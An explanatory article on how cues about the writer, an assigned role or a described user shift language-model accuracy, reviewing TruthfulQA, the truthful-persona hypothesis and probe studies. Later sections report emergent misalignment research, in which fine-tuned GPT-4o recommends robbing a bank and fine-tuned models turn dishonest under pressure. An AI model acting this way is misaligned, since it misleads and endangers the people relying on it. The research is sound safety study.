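# How the implied writer, the assigned role and the described user affect the accuracy of language model answers

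## Why would a model's answer depend on who seems to be writing?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Its developers train it on writing by many people, including encyclopedia editors, chemists, forum regulars, novelists and people who sell healing crystals. Because the model learns from writers who differ in how often they are right, its answer to the same question can change with the surrounding text. That text may suggest who wrote it, assign the model a role, or describe the person asking. Researchers have tested whether each of these affects accuracy, meaning the share of questions that a model answers correctly.

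### Predicting text by many writers

A language model takes the text so far, called the context, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. In training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that actually followed, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to give that token a higher probability next time. This procedure rewards predicting the text accurately, whether or not the text is true. If most people who write about smashing a mirror then mention seven years of bad luck, a good predictor will give those words a high probability.

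This stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. After a question, it may write an answer, more questions as on an exam sheet, or a rude reply from a stranger, since all of these follow questions on the web. For a chat product, developers train the base model further on requests paired with good replies. They usually add preference training, in which human raters compare answers and the training raises the probability of the kind they prefer. The resulting instruction-tuned model replies as an assistant to most things a user types. It still predicts tokens from a context, so patterns learned in the first stage can survive the second, though how many do is an empirical question.

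### What good prediction requires

The web is full of contradictions, but a single document is mostly consistent because one person with one set of beliefs wrote it. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) builds on this observation. If a text starts to set out the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient, predicting the next sentence well requires some estimate of what else such an author would believe, even though hardly anyone holds this belief and it is presumably false. Andreas claims that during prediction, models sometimes form rough, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the context, and that these representations causally affect the text the model then generates.

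He illustrates both with a toy encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author. Type A authors accept one set of propositions, type B authors accept a different set, and type O authors accept everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network on them (an LSTM, a design older than the one behind current chatbots). When he sampled new articles from the network, 31% were consistent with a type A author, 33% with a type B author, and the remaining 36% only with type O. The network had learned to stay with one author throughout an article, even though the training articles weren't labelled by author.

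Andreas used a linear probe to check what the network represented internally. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. From the activations at the fifth token, the probe identified the author's type with 98% accuracy on articles it had not been trained on. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Andreas therefore also set the network's starting state to the average state for type A articles, and it then generated type A propositions 89% of the time.

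Andreas's survey has less evidence from real text. The clearest example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 on 82 million Amazon reviews. A single unit in the network indicated whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and setting that unit's value high or low changed the sentiment of the reviews the network generated. Andreas acknowledges that results like this cover only narrow aspects of belief and intention, all in English.

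Current models can infer far more about writers than that. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text, with no web access and no list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous, never-published reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. It also gave the correct username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. Success depended heavily on how much of a person's writing the model had probably seen in training. Because the models were asked to identify the writer, the experiment doesn't show whether they use such information unprompted when answering a question about medicine or tax law.

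### The arithmetic of a mixture

If a model does carry an estimate of who is writing, the probability it gives to an answer breaks up like this:

P(answer | context) = Σ_w P(w | context) × P(answer | w, context)

Here w runs over writers, or kinds of writer. The first factor is the probability that the writer is of kind w, given the text so far. The second is the probability that such a writer would give this answer at this point. The formula is the law of total probability, so it holds for any ideal predictor of text by many authors. Applying it to real networks assumes that they compute something close to the two factors, which could be false.

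Suppose reliable writers are right 90% of the time and careless writers 40% of the time. If the context makes the two equally likely, the model is right with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. If the context also includes a cue that is four times as common in text by reliable writers, perhaps a properly formatted citation, the odds become 4 to 1, or probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Accuracy then rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. An equally strong cue for careless writers would instead lower accuracy from 0.65 to 0.50.

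Each further cue helps less. A second, independent cue of the same strength raises the odds to 16 to 1 and accuracy to about 87%. No cue can raise accuracy above 90%, because even when the context makes it certain that the writer is reliable, the output is only what reliable writers would say, which is right 90% of the time. A cue about the writer changes whose knowledge or mistakes the output reproduces, without adding knowledge to the model. Cues should therefore matter little where the two kinds of writer are right about equally often, and a lot where one kind consistently repeats a myth. Cues also work only if truthful writers can be recognised from their text, and the truthful-persona hypothesis proposes that they share enough features to make this possible.

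This arithmetic assumes that the model draws its answers at random in proportion to their probabilities. Many experiments instead use greedy decoding, where the model always outputs the most probable token. Suppose a question about a popular myth has only two possible answers, and reliable writers get it right 90% of the time and careless writers 5% of the time. If the model treats both kinds of writer as equally likely, the true answer has a probability of 47.5% and the myth 52.5%, so greedy decoding produces the myth every time. If the odds shift to 55 to 45 in favor of a reliable writer, the true answer rises to just under 52% and greedy decoding produces it every time. A weak cue can therefore change the answer when the two probabilities are close, while a strong cue may not change it when they are far apart. Greedy decoding can also raise accuracy above the 90% ceiling if reliable writers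 make their mistakes on different questions, because the most common answer among them is then right more often than any one of them is.

### Implied writer, assigned role, described user

Picture a prompt that begins "You are a cardiologist", goes on to state that the person asking left school at fourteen, and ends with a question about chest pain in clumsy, misspelled English. Three identities are in play:

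- The implied writer is the kind of author that the text so far suggests, whose continuation the model predicts. The misspellings bear on this directly.
- The assigned role is the identity that the prompt gives to the model, here a cardiologist.
- The described user is the person asking, as a biography or statement in the prompt presents them, here someone with little schooling.

Of the three, only the implied writer appears in the formula, as w. The assigned role and the described user are statements within the context, and they affect the answer only by shifting the estimate of the writer or what a given writer would say. The formula therefore doesn't justify treating all three as one "persona" and moving findings freely between them.

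An example from Andreas shows that a story can describe a character as uninformed without making its narrator less informed. He prompted a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with a story in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the story described Pat as a physicist, Pat predicted in the model's continuation that both would fall at the same rate. When it described Pat as new to the demonstration, Pat predicted that the ball would land first, but the narrator then called this incorrect and gave the right physics.

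On the simplest reading, a description of the user should also not affect accuracy, just as a doctor who writes to a patient with little schooling does not forget any medicine. But the description could affect accuracy indirectly. People write differently for different readers and leave things out for some of them, which would change the second factor in the formula. Preference training could also teach a model to fit its answer to the person, if raters liked answers that did so.

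An assigned role such as "You are a lawyer" gives a base model fairly weak evidence that a lawyer wrote the next paragraph. Lawyers do not open their memos that way, and on the web the line more plausibly opens a role-playing game, a classroom exercise or a saved prompt. An instruction-tuned model has been trained to follow such lines and will usually pick up a lawyer's vocabulary. It can do that and still be wrong about the law, so an experiment has to measure whether its answers are correct.

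### TruthfulQA

The best-known early test of these ideas comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), although the paper set out to study a different problem. It measures what it calls imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because they are common in its training text. Its 817 questions, in 38 categories, invite popular misconceptions, for example about whether coughing can stop a heart attack or what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Lin, Hilton and Evans selected 437 of them by trying candidate questions on GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently got right. They wrote the other 380 without that check.

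An answer counts as truthful here if it contains no false claims, so a model that replies "I have no comment" to every question scores 100%. Lin and colleagues therefore also scored whether each answer was informative.

In 2021, the best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, against 94% for a human participant. Larger models generally did worse. Within the GPT-3 family, truthfulness fell from 37% for the smallest version to 20% for the largest. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version replied only that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative, while the largest said you get seven years of bad luck. This is what we would expect if models imitate human writers, since a larger model is better at predicting what all kinds of writers would say, including superstitious ones. Lin and colleagues checked this explanation by changing one to three words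 in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and the larger models did better on the changed questions.

TruthfulQA also tested the largest GPT-3 with several prompts, and these results are the most relevant to the implied writer. The default prompt is a short run of trivia questions with plain answers. The "helpful" prompt attributes the same trivia answers to a Professor Smith, who is told to research carefully, avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The "harmful" prompt gives three questions with a conspiracy theorist's answers. Two others imitate a blog post and a chat between two usernames, and a final condition uses no prompt.

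| Prompt | Truthful | Informative | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |
| Default trivia | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| None | 28.9% | 94.0% | 23.4% |
| Blog post | 35.7% | 86.9% | 24.0% |
| Chat | 47.5% | 75.0% | 23.3% |
| Professor Smith | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |

Andreas cites the gap between the professor and the conspiracy theorist as evidence that GPT-3 picks up an author's goals from the context. (He puts the default at roughly 38%, but Lin and colleagues report 20.4%.) The first column appears to support him strongly, but the last column supports him much less. The Professor Smith prompt raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by about three percentage points over the default, and two anonymous usernames did slightly better. Most of the professor's advantage came from the model declining to answer, as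 the prompt instructed. The prompt also combines a title, instructions and worked examples, so it cannot isolate the effect of an identity.

The conspiracy prompt is better evidence because answers stayed as informative as under the default prompt, while the share that were both informative and truthful fell from 18.2% to 10.9%. The clearest effect in this data is therefore that answers got worse when the prompt looked like the work of an unreliable writer. A prompt that seemed to come from a careful writer mainly reduced the number of answers.

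Newer models score far higher. *Retrieval-augmented Decoding for Improving Truthfulness in Open-ended Generation* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, gave truthful answers to 63.8% of the questions and informative answers to 85.4%. A Gemini model judged these answers, whereas Lin and colleagues had used human judges. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 post from the team behind the benchmark, introduced a version with two answer options per question. The team judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level on this version, though they had no human score for it. They also found that larger models no longer do worse, even among base models. Base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, which the team attributes to the later stages of training.

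However, a high score on TruthfulQA's two-option multiple-choice format could partly reflect a model's ability to recognize how true answers tend to be phrased. *Judging by the cover*, an audit from September 2026, trained a classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as their length and whether they open with a negation. The classifier picked out true answers 68.9% of the time without processing the questions, where chance is 50%. That is higher than the scores of 16 of the 18 models on one public leaderboard, though the comparison is loose because the leaderboard measures something different.

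Many experiments on roles and users rely on a different kind of test, usually MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right. Wrong answers on MMLU usually come from missing knowledge or a slip in reasoning, and only occasionally from a widely repeated myth. Scores on the two tests can also move in opposite directions. A prompt that makes a model decline to answer more often will raise its truthfulness on TruthfulQA and lower its accuracy on MMLU, where declining counts as a wrong answer.

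## What is the truthful-persona hypothesis, and how well is it supported?

A cue about the writer can improve an answer only if truthful writers have something recognisable in common. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that truthful writers do share such features, and that models learn to use them. Other researchers had shown that they could often use a probe on a model's activations to tell whether a statement is true. Joshi, Rando and colleagues wanted to explain how this is possible when nobody labels the training text as true or false, since a model trained on such text might be expected to repeat whichever claim is most common.

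Joshi and colleagues count text as truthful if it agrees with facts that most experts in the field accept. They count it as untruthful if it makes plausible but false claims that people make on the web, such as that blood type shapes personality. They exclude claims that a model makes up with no basis in its training text, so the hypothesis doesn't cover invented court cases or references.

### Clusters of writers

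The hypothesis starts from a picture of how the training text came about, with three levels:

- A persona, written λ, is a group of writers who resemble one another.
- An agent, θ, is a single source of text with its own beliefs and style, such as the BBC or the conspiracy site InfoWars. The persona makes some kinds of agent more likely than others: θ ~ p(θ | λ).
- A text, x, depends on the agent who writes it: x ~ p(x | θ).

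An agent is one writer w in the previous section's mixture formula, and the persona is a new level above it. The model needs that level because no writer covers every topic. An epidemiologist, for example, may be reliable on vaccines and never mention astrology.

Suppose half of all writers are right about vaccines and half are right about astrology. If the two are unrelated, a writer who makes a correct remark about vaccines still has a 50% chance of being right about astrology. Now suppose instead that half of writers are right 90% of the time on every topic and the other half are right 10% of the time. A correct remark about vaccines then makes it 90% likely that the writer belongs to the truthful group, and the chance that the same writer is right about astrology rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

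Joshi and colleagues make two claims about this picture:

- From the context, a model infers whether it is continuing text by a truthful or an untruthful group of writers. It represents this in its activations and generates text to match.
- A model can do this only if the writers of truthful text share features in the training data.

The two claims don't specify which features define the persona. Formal prose would qualify, and so would agreement on a few well-known facts. A cluster based on formal prose would also include a fair amount of well-written nonsense, so both claims could be right even if the persona tracks the style of truthful text more closely than its accuracy.

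### Predicting truthfulness before the answer

To test whether models infer a persona from context, Joshi and colleagues used Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA. Alpaca answered the TruthfulQA questions with greedy decoding, and GPT-judge, a version of GPT-3 that Lin and colleagues had trained on human ratings, marked each answer as truthful or not. Joshi and colleagues then trained a linear probe to predict the mark from Alpaca's activations on the question, before it had generated any of the answer. They trained the probe on half of the questions, tested it on the other half, and repeated this with 20 random splits.

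The best probe, at the model's 17th layer, reached about 65% F1. Precision is the share of the probe's "truthful" predictions that are right, and recall is the share of all truthful answers that it identifies. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. Joshi and colleagues report a weighted version, which averages the F1 scores for truthful and untruthful answers in proportion to how many there are of each.

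The probe's signal is fairly weak. Alpaca answered about 39% of questions truthfully in another of the paper's tests, and a probe that guessed at random in those proportions would get a weighted F1 of 0.39² + 0.61², or 52%. The probe's reported plain accuracy is up to about 70%, whereas always predicting "untruthful" would be right about 61% of the time.

The probe's score rose as it was given activations from later in the question, and was highest at the end. On the instruction that came before the question, the probe did no better than chance. That result is weak as a control because it was almost inevitable. The instruction was the same every time, and the model had not yet processed anything that distinguished one question from another. Comparing topics was a more useful check. The probe beat chance in five of the six largest categories, so it wasn't only sorting easy topics from hard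 ones. It did much better on economics than on stereotypes, which Joshi and colleagues take as a possible sign of several smaller clusters of truthful writers.

The whole result could also be explained by some questions being harder than others. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same experiment on ordinary trivia, where no popular myth separates truthful writers from the rest. In six open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, a simple probe on the question predicted whether the model would answer correctly. After training on trivia, the probe also worked for questions about which country a city is in, when a notable person was born and which country won an Olympic event, but it failed on mathematical word problems. Where models answered "I don't know" unprompted, this correlated strongly with the probe's score, so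 the probe was probably measuring something like confidence.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained a classifier on the question text alone. It did slightly better than the probe on trivia but much worse on the other sets of facts. Joshi and colleagues report no such comparison for TruthfulQA, and a classifier given only the questions might have come close to their 65%. Activations contain information about difficulty that a probe could use. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that linear probes can predict, from activations that precede the answer, both how hard humans find a question and how often the model will succeed at it.

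Joshi and colleagues suspect that their probe responded to the style of the question or to false presuppositions in it. The question "Why does a broken mirror bring bad luck?", for example, presupposes the superstition. On the persona account, this suggests a superstitious writer, and the model answers as such a writer would. But the question is also harder to answer well, because the reply has to reject the premise. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to keep the question fixed and vary only the signs of who wrote it, which the probe experiment doesn't do.

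### Training on true answers, and on false ones

The fine-tuning experiment, which trains a model further on a small set of examples, is better evidence because it changes the model and measures the effect. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions, then tested it on the other 164. They fine-tuned another copy on false answers to the same questions. The facts in the training questions don't help answer the test questions. For example, learning that blood type doesn't influence personality doesn't help with a question about whether one day's weather reflects the climate. If the model trained on true answers still improves, something more general must have changed.

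As a further test, they turned a set of misconceptions from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, into 83 questions on topics that TruthfulQA doesn't cover. To check whether practice at answering questions was enough to produce the effect, they fine-tuned copies of Alpaca on the same number of examples from TriviaQA (trivia questions) and MS MARCO (questions people typed into a search engine). The table gives the percentage of truthful answers, with 95% confidence intervals.

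| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, GPT-judge | TruthfulQA, human raters | BIG-bench misconceptions, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 ± 7.4 | 31.7 ± 7.1 | 54.2 ± 10.7 |
| True answers | 74.4 ± 6.6 | 58.0 ± 7.5 | 59.4 ± 10.5 |
| False answers | 9.8 ± 4.5 | 6.7 ± 3.8 | 30.7 ± 9.9 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 ± 6.5 | 15.2 ± 5.4 | 45.3 ± 10.7 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 ± 7.4 | 21.3 ± 6.2 | 49.2 ± 10.7 |

As measured by GPT-judge, true answers raised truthfulness on the unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, and false answers lowered it to 10%. The researchers also rated the answers themselves, and gave every version of the model a lower score than GPT-judge did. Lin and colleagues had found GPT-judge 90–96% accurate on models outside its training data, but here it must have disagreed with the researchers on at least 16% of the truthful model's answers. The improvement from true answers is still large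 in the human ratings, at 26 percentage points compared with 35 in GPT-judge's.

The gain from training on true answers nearly disappears outside TruthfulQA. On the BIG-bench questions, it was about five points, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers still cut truthfulness from 54% to 31%. GPT-3 showed a similar asymmetry when Lin and colleagues varied its prompt. A conspiracy theorist's answers in the prompt clearly made the model less truthful, while Professor Smith's mostly made it decline to answer. Joshi and colleagues report whether Alpaca's answers were truthful but not whether they were informative, so a similar reluctance to answer could explain part of its gain.

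If the truthful-persona hypothesis is right, a training example shifts the model only if truthful writers and other writers would answer it differently. Suppose truthful writers get a myth question right 90% of the time and the others 10% of the time. One true answer then multiplies the odds in favor of the truthful cluster by nine. If both groups name the capital of France correctly 90% of the time, a correct answer leaves the odds unchanged. Training on the ordinary questions in the trivia controls should therefore have little effect, and training on MS MARCO did have little effect as scored by GPT-judge.

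Correct TriviaQA answers, however, made the model less truthful, and under both kinds of rating the drop was larger than the confidence intervals can explain. The hypothesis doesn't predict this. A plausible cause is the style of trivia answers, which are short and never hedge. A model that copies a quiz contestant's readiness to answer will tend to give the famous answer, which on TruthfulQA is usually the myth. GPT-3 was also less truthful after a prompt of plain trivia answers than with no prompt.

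Joshi and colleagues also fine-tuned models with whole groups of categories left out. One group had 104 questions on misconceptions, another 283 on specialised fields such as law and nutrition, and another 104 on stereotypes, conspiracies, superstitions and similar falsehoods. Truthfulness still improved on the omitted questions, to nearly the level reached by training on all the categories. Fine-tuning on 20% of the data worked as well as fine-tuning on 80%. Putting 20 examples in the prompt, without any training, also produced a substantial gain, though 10 examples did not. Joshi and colleagues took the gains from so few examples as a sign that the truthful persona was already in the model and the examples only had to bring it out.

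But a few examples can also teach a simple rule, such as "deny whatever the question suggests." Because TruthfulQA questions invite misconceptions, this rule works well in nearly every category, including those that Joshi and colleagues left out. They acknowledge in a footnote that many questions contain false presuppositions and that "no" is often the right answer. *Judging by the cover*, the audit that sorted true answers from false ones by surface features alone, reports that 25% of the true answers in the two-option version of TruthfulQA open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. The audit also tested what classifiers learn from such data, using 131 questions for which the false answer has the negation, the hedging and the extra length. A language model generated these questions, and the researchers verified them by hand. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from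 Meta, and trained on TruthfulQA to tell true answers from false ones got only 26.7% of the reversed questions right, evidently because it had learned the cues.

This doesn't prove that Alpaca learned them too, because the audit concerned classifiers that label finished answers, whereas Alpaca wrote its own. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) has the same limitation. It describes a simple decision tree that could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. *Judging by the cover* also cautions that a negative answer is often appropriate when a question is about a misconception. Still, a rule about denying myths would produce the gains in the held-out categories and the rapid learning, and could well produce the weak transfer to BIG-bench. A truthful persona would also explain the gains and the rapid learning, but it should have transferred better to BIG-bench.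 Joshi and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by fine-tuning on surprising truths, questions whose correct answer is "yes" even though it sounds doubtful.

### An invented arithmetic

None of these tests addresses the claim about training data, that a model can form a truthful persona only if truthful writers share features. Testing that claim directly would require rewriting the web so that truthful writers no longer resemble one another and then retraining Alpaca on it, which is not possible. Joshi and colleagues instead created a small, artificial arithmetic setting in which they controlled what each writer wrote.

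Each line of training text in this world has the form "agent | x op y = z", where the agent is a token that names the writer. Each operator has two meanings, and the researchers picked one at random to count as true. If the true meaning is addition and the false one is subtraction, then 3 op 2 equals 5 according to a truthful agent and 1 according to an untruthful one. Most of the operators actually used were more complicated. One adds the first digit of x + 4 to the first digit of y + y, while its false counterpart adds the last digit of y + y to the first two digits of x. For x = 31 and y = 47, the true result is 3 + 9 = 12 and the false result is 4 + 31 = 35. No agent is entirely consistent. An agent who is truthful about an operator uses its true meaning at least 80% of the time, and one who is untruthful about it does so at most 20% of the time.

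They trained small four-layer transformers, the design behind current chatbots, on this text. One experiment had four agents and between 8 and 20 operators. In the clustered version of the data, agents A and B were truthful about every operator, and C and D were untruthful about every one. In the unclustered version, each agent was truthful about a separate set of operators. Both versions contained many true and false equations, but only in the clustered version was an agent that was truthful about one operator also truthful about the others.

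The researchers then trained a probe to predict from the activations at the equals sign whether the network's answer would be truthful. They trained it on half of the operators and tested it on the rest, so it couldn't succeed by memorising which agent was right about which operator. The probe did better with clustered data for every number of operators they tried. With unclustered data, its scores varied much more from run to run.

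A further experiment tested behaviour, using seven agents and four operators. Agents D to G never used the fourth operator in training. On the other three operators, G was always truthful, D never was, and E and F were in between. The network then had to complete equations in which these agents used the fourth operator. When A and B were truthful about all four operators and C about none, the network gave G's equations true answers and D's equations false ones. When A, B and C were each truthful about only two operators, with little overlap, it tended to give G's equations false answers. Its prediction for G followed the agent most like G, which shared G's true beliefs on two operators but used the false meaning of the fourth. Joshi and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times with operators drawn at random, and the predictions for D and G varied much less with clustered data.

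This is the best evidence for the claim about training data, because the researchers changed the data and the behaviour changed with it. However, the clustered data also contained more truthful answers. Two of the three fully trained agents were truthful about each operator, compared with an average of one and a half in the unclustered data. This difference can't explain the whole result, because the network trained on the clustered data still generalised untruthfully for D.

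A more serious limit is that "true" is only a label in this experiment. One meaning was chosen at random to be true, and the agents who used it were called "truthful". The network learned to tell two groups of agents apart and to predict that a member of a group would agree with the rest of it on a new question, but nothing in the data marked either group as right. The experiment therefore explains how a model could connect truthful writers across topics, but it would explain equally well how a model connects believers in unrelated conspiracy theories. Something else, such as the prompt or fine-tuning, has to direct the model to the truthful group.

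Joshi and colleagues list further differences between their data and real text. Every equation came with a token that named its agent, whereas a model trained on web text has to infer the writer from the text. That inference is a large part of what the hypothesis is supposed to explain. The true and false meanings were also equally hard to compute, while in real text the truth may be easier or harder to model than falsehoods. Finally, their truthful agents agreed on nearly everything, whereas experts disagree more.

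The definition of a persona is also broad enough to include competing explanations. For example, the web might contain a modest number of claims that fact-checking sites have labelled true or false, and a model could classify other statements by how similar they are to these. Joshi and colleagues say their definition covers this case. Such breadth makes the hypothesis less informative, because it is hard to name a way of learning truthfulness from text that would count against it.

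A final experiment examined whether the network first identifies the writer and then computes that writer's result, or computes both results and chooses between them. For the fourth operator, Joshi and colleagues trained one probe to predict the true answer from the network's last layer and another to predict the false answer. Depending on the agent, the probe for the true answer was right 92–100% of the time, and the probe for the false answer 79–96% of the time. Control probes, trained to predict the result of an unrelated operator, were right 45–48% and 24–25% of the time. Even for G, the consistently truthful agent, the probe recovered the false answer 79% of the time. The network apparently computed both answers and then output the one that fit the agent.

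If large models do the same, fine-tuning on truthful answers needs to change only which answer the model selects. That would fit how quickly Alpaca changed. Joshi and colleagues left testing this on larger models to later work.

### When wrong answers spread

Most of the relevant work since then has followed up the harmful half of the fine-tuning result. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned models were also less truthful. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites an accuracy of 47.4% for them on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, lower than the original GPT-4o's.

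Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) then showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that the effect isn't limited to code. They had GPT-4o generate 6,000 requests in each of eight fields, including health, law, maths and car maintenance, and write a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong reply to each request. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the wrong replies from any single field made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on the correct ones didn't. When a copy trained on wrong advice about cars was asked for quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

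Wang and colleagues explain this much as Joshi and colleagues would, and they describe their findings as consistent with the truthful-persona hypothesis. A model trained on ordinary text learns to represent many kinds of character. Fine-tuning then makes the wrong replies more likely, and one way it can do this is by making the model favor a character who would give such replies. That character also affects the model's answers on other subjects, such as banks and Ponzi schemes. In the mixture formula, a prompt changes the model's estimate of the writer for one conversation, while fine-tuning changes the estimate it starts with in every conversation.

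They found such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on wrong advice. The most influential, which they call the toxic persona, is active in web text mainly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed their misbehavior. Researchers had no comparable test in 2023 for the persona they suspected in Alpaca.

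The details fit the truthful-persona hypothesis less well. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make its factual answers worse. Strengthening other features did, including one that responds to sarcasm and satire. Joshi and colleagues had pictured an untruthful writer as someone who sincerely believes a conspiracy site, but the features that Wang and colleagues found are associated with villains and satirists, who say false things for effect.

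Training a model on honest mistakes seems to affect its other answers much less. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on poor answers that real people had written to maths questions, and on vulnerable functions from public code. Among the models that stayed coherent, less than 1% of replies were misaligned. A wrong step in a maths solution is weak evidence about the writer, since careful people make mistakes too. One dangerous error in a fluent, detailed medical reply is harder to attribute to carelessness, and subtly wrong advice did produce slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

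However, the source and format of the text may matter as much as the writer's intent. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that activates the features behind emergent misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic requests and replies with the same content did. So further training on web text may not make the assistant behave like a character, even when the text clearly depicts that character.

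Misalignment and dishonesty are different from inaccuracy. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured dishonesty separately. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on insecure code, wrong maths or wrong medical advice, then tested it on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's statements under pressure with its answers to the same questions in a neutral setting. A model loses points for contradicting itself to please an employer, regardless of how much it knows. On one part of the test, the honesty score fell from 56.9 to 34.3 after training on wrong maths and from 55.1 to 38.0 after training on wrong medical advice. The score did not always fall. For example, training on wrong maths raised it on the part that tests willingness to write disinformation.

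Hu and colleagues also mixed wrong medical advice into an ordinary instruction-following dataset. When the wrong advice made up 1% of the data, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score fell by 25% relative to the original model, though Llama's fell by only 8%. Knowledge was unaffected, with Llama scoring 69.8% on MMLU after training on the ordinary data alone and 69.5% when 20% of the data was wrong advice. The models still gave the right answers in ordinary tests but departed from them under pressure, as one would expect if the training had changed which answers they gave without changing their knowledge.

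The change is also easy to undo. Wang and colleagues took GPT-4o after its training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct health advice. After 35 training steps, only 0.5% of its replies were misaligned, even though the advice had nothing to do with code. This is better evidence than the Alpaca result that improvement can spread from one field to another, because no rule about denying myths could have produced it. But the training restored an assistant that had been well behaved before, so the result gives no reason to think that the same treatment would make an ordinary assistant more accurate.

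*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning both brings a different character forward and damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. In the study, models answered questionnaires in various roles, and after harmful fine-tuning their answers within a single role varied more from one attempt to the next. On this view, an apparently untruthful persona is partly the result of the model becoming worse at maintaining any persona.

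The effect also varies by topic. Before fine-tuning, OLMo 3 7B, an open model, gave replies that a judge considered aligned more than 95% of the time. After training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, it gave misaligned replies more than 40% of the time, according to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026). This rate varied widely among the 44 test questions and was generally highest for those about safety and harm, which are closest to the bad advice in the training data.

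### One cluster or several

If a model has a single truthful persona, its activations should contain one signal for truth that is much the same across subjects such as medicine and logic. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested this with probes for five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on one kind often transferred poorly to another. A probe trained on all five did well, so there is some general signal, but there are also signals specific to one kind of truth or shared by a few. Intervening on the specific signals changed the model's behavior more effectively than intervening on the general one. These results fit the suspicion of Joshi and colleagues that there are smaller clusters, which they raised because their probe did well on economics and badly on stereotypes.

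There is better support for the idea that models represent characters before they are trained as assistants. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed directions in activation space that correspond to traits such as evil and sycophancy while a model learned to predict text. Most of the change in these directions came early in training, though they continued to be refined until the end. But a direction for evil is quite different from a direction for factual accuracy. Wang and colleagues were able to make GPT-4o more evil without making it less accurate, and a model might similarly adopt the manner of a reliable writer without becoming more accurate.

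## Do models learn to trust some sources more than others?

The persona experiments leave a model to work out for itself who wrote a text. Researchers can remove that step by putting the source at the top of each training document, for instance as a web address, and then measuring what the model learns. Such a label could have any of three effects:

- Learning: the model stores more of what the labelled source wrote, true or false.
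- Believing: the model answers later questions as if the source were right, even with no label in the prompt.
- Imitating: when the label does appear in the prompt, the model writes what the source would write.

A model can memorize a source's text and imitate its style without trusting its claims. For example, it could store thousands of a tabloid's horoscopes and write a convincing new one whenever the tabloid's name appears, but still keep astrology out of its answers about anyone's career. Memorization, imitation and trust could each raise a test score, so a higher score alone doesn't show that a model trusts a source.

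### Learning more from a marked source

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge a model can store. They generated biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as birth date, university and employer, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. They then trained small models similar to GPT-2 from scratch, with roughly 1 million to 500 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when trained on each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when trained on each fact 100 times.

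Next, Allen-Zhu and Li diluted the text so that only an eighth of it came from the useful biographies, with each fact still appearing 100 times. The rest described people from a pool of 100 million, so large that most of them never appeared in a typical run. The amount of useful knowledge that the models stored fell by a factor of 20, but by only a factor of 2 when a special token was placed at the start of every useful biography. With the token and longer training, in which each useful fact appeared 300 times, the loss disappeared.

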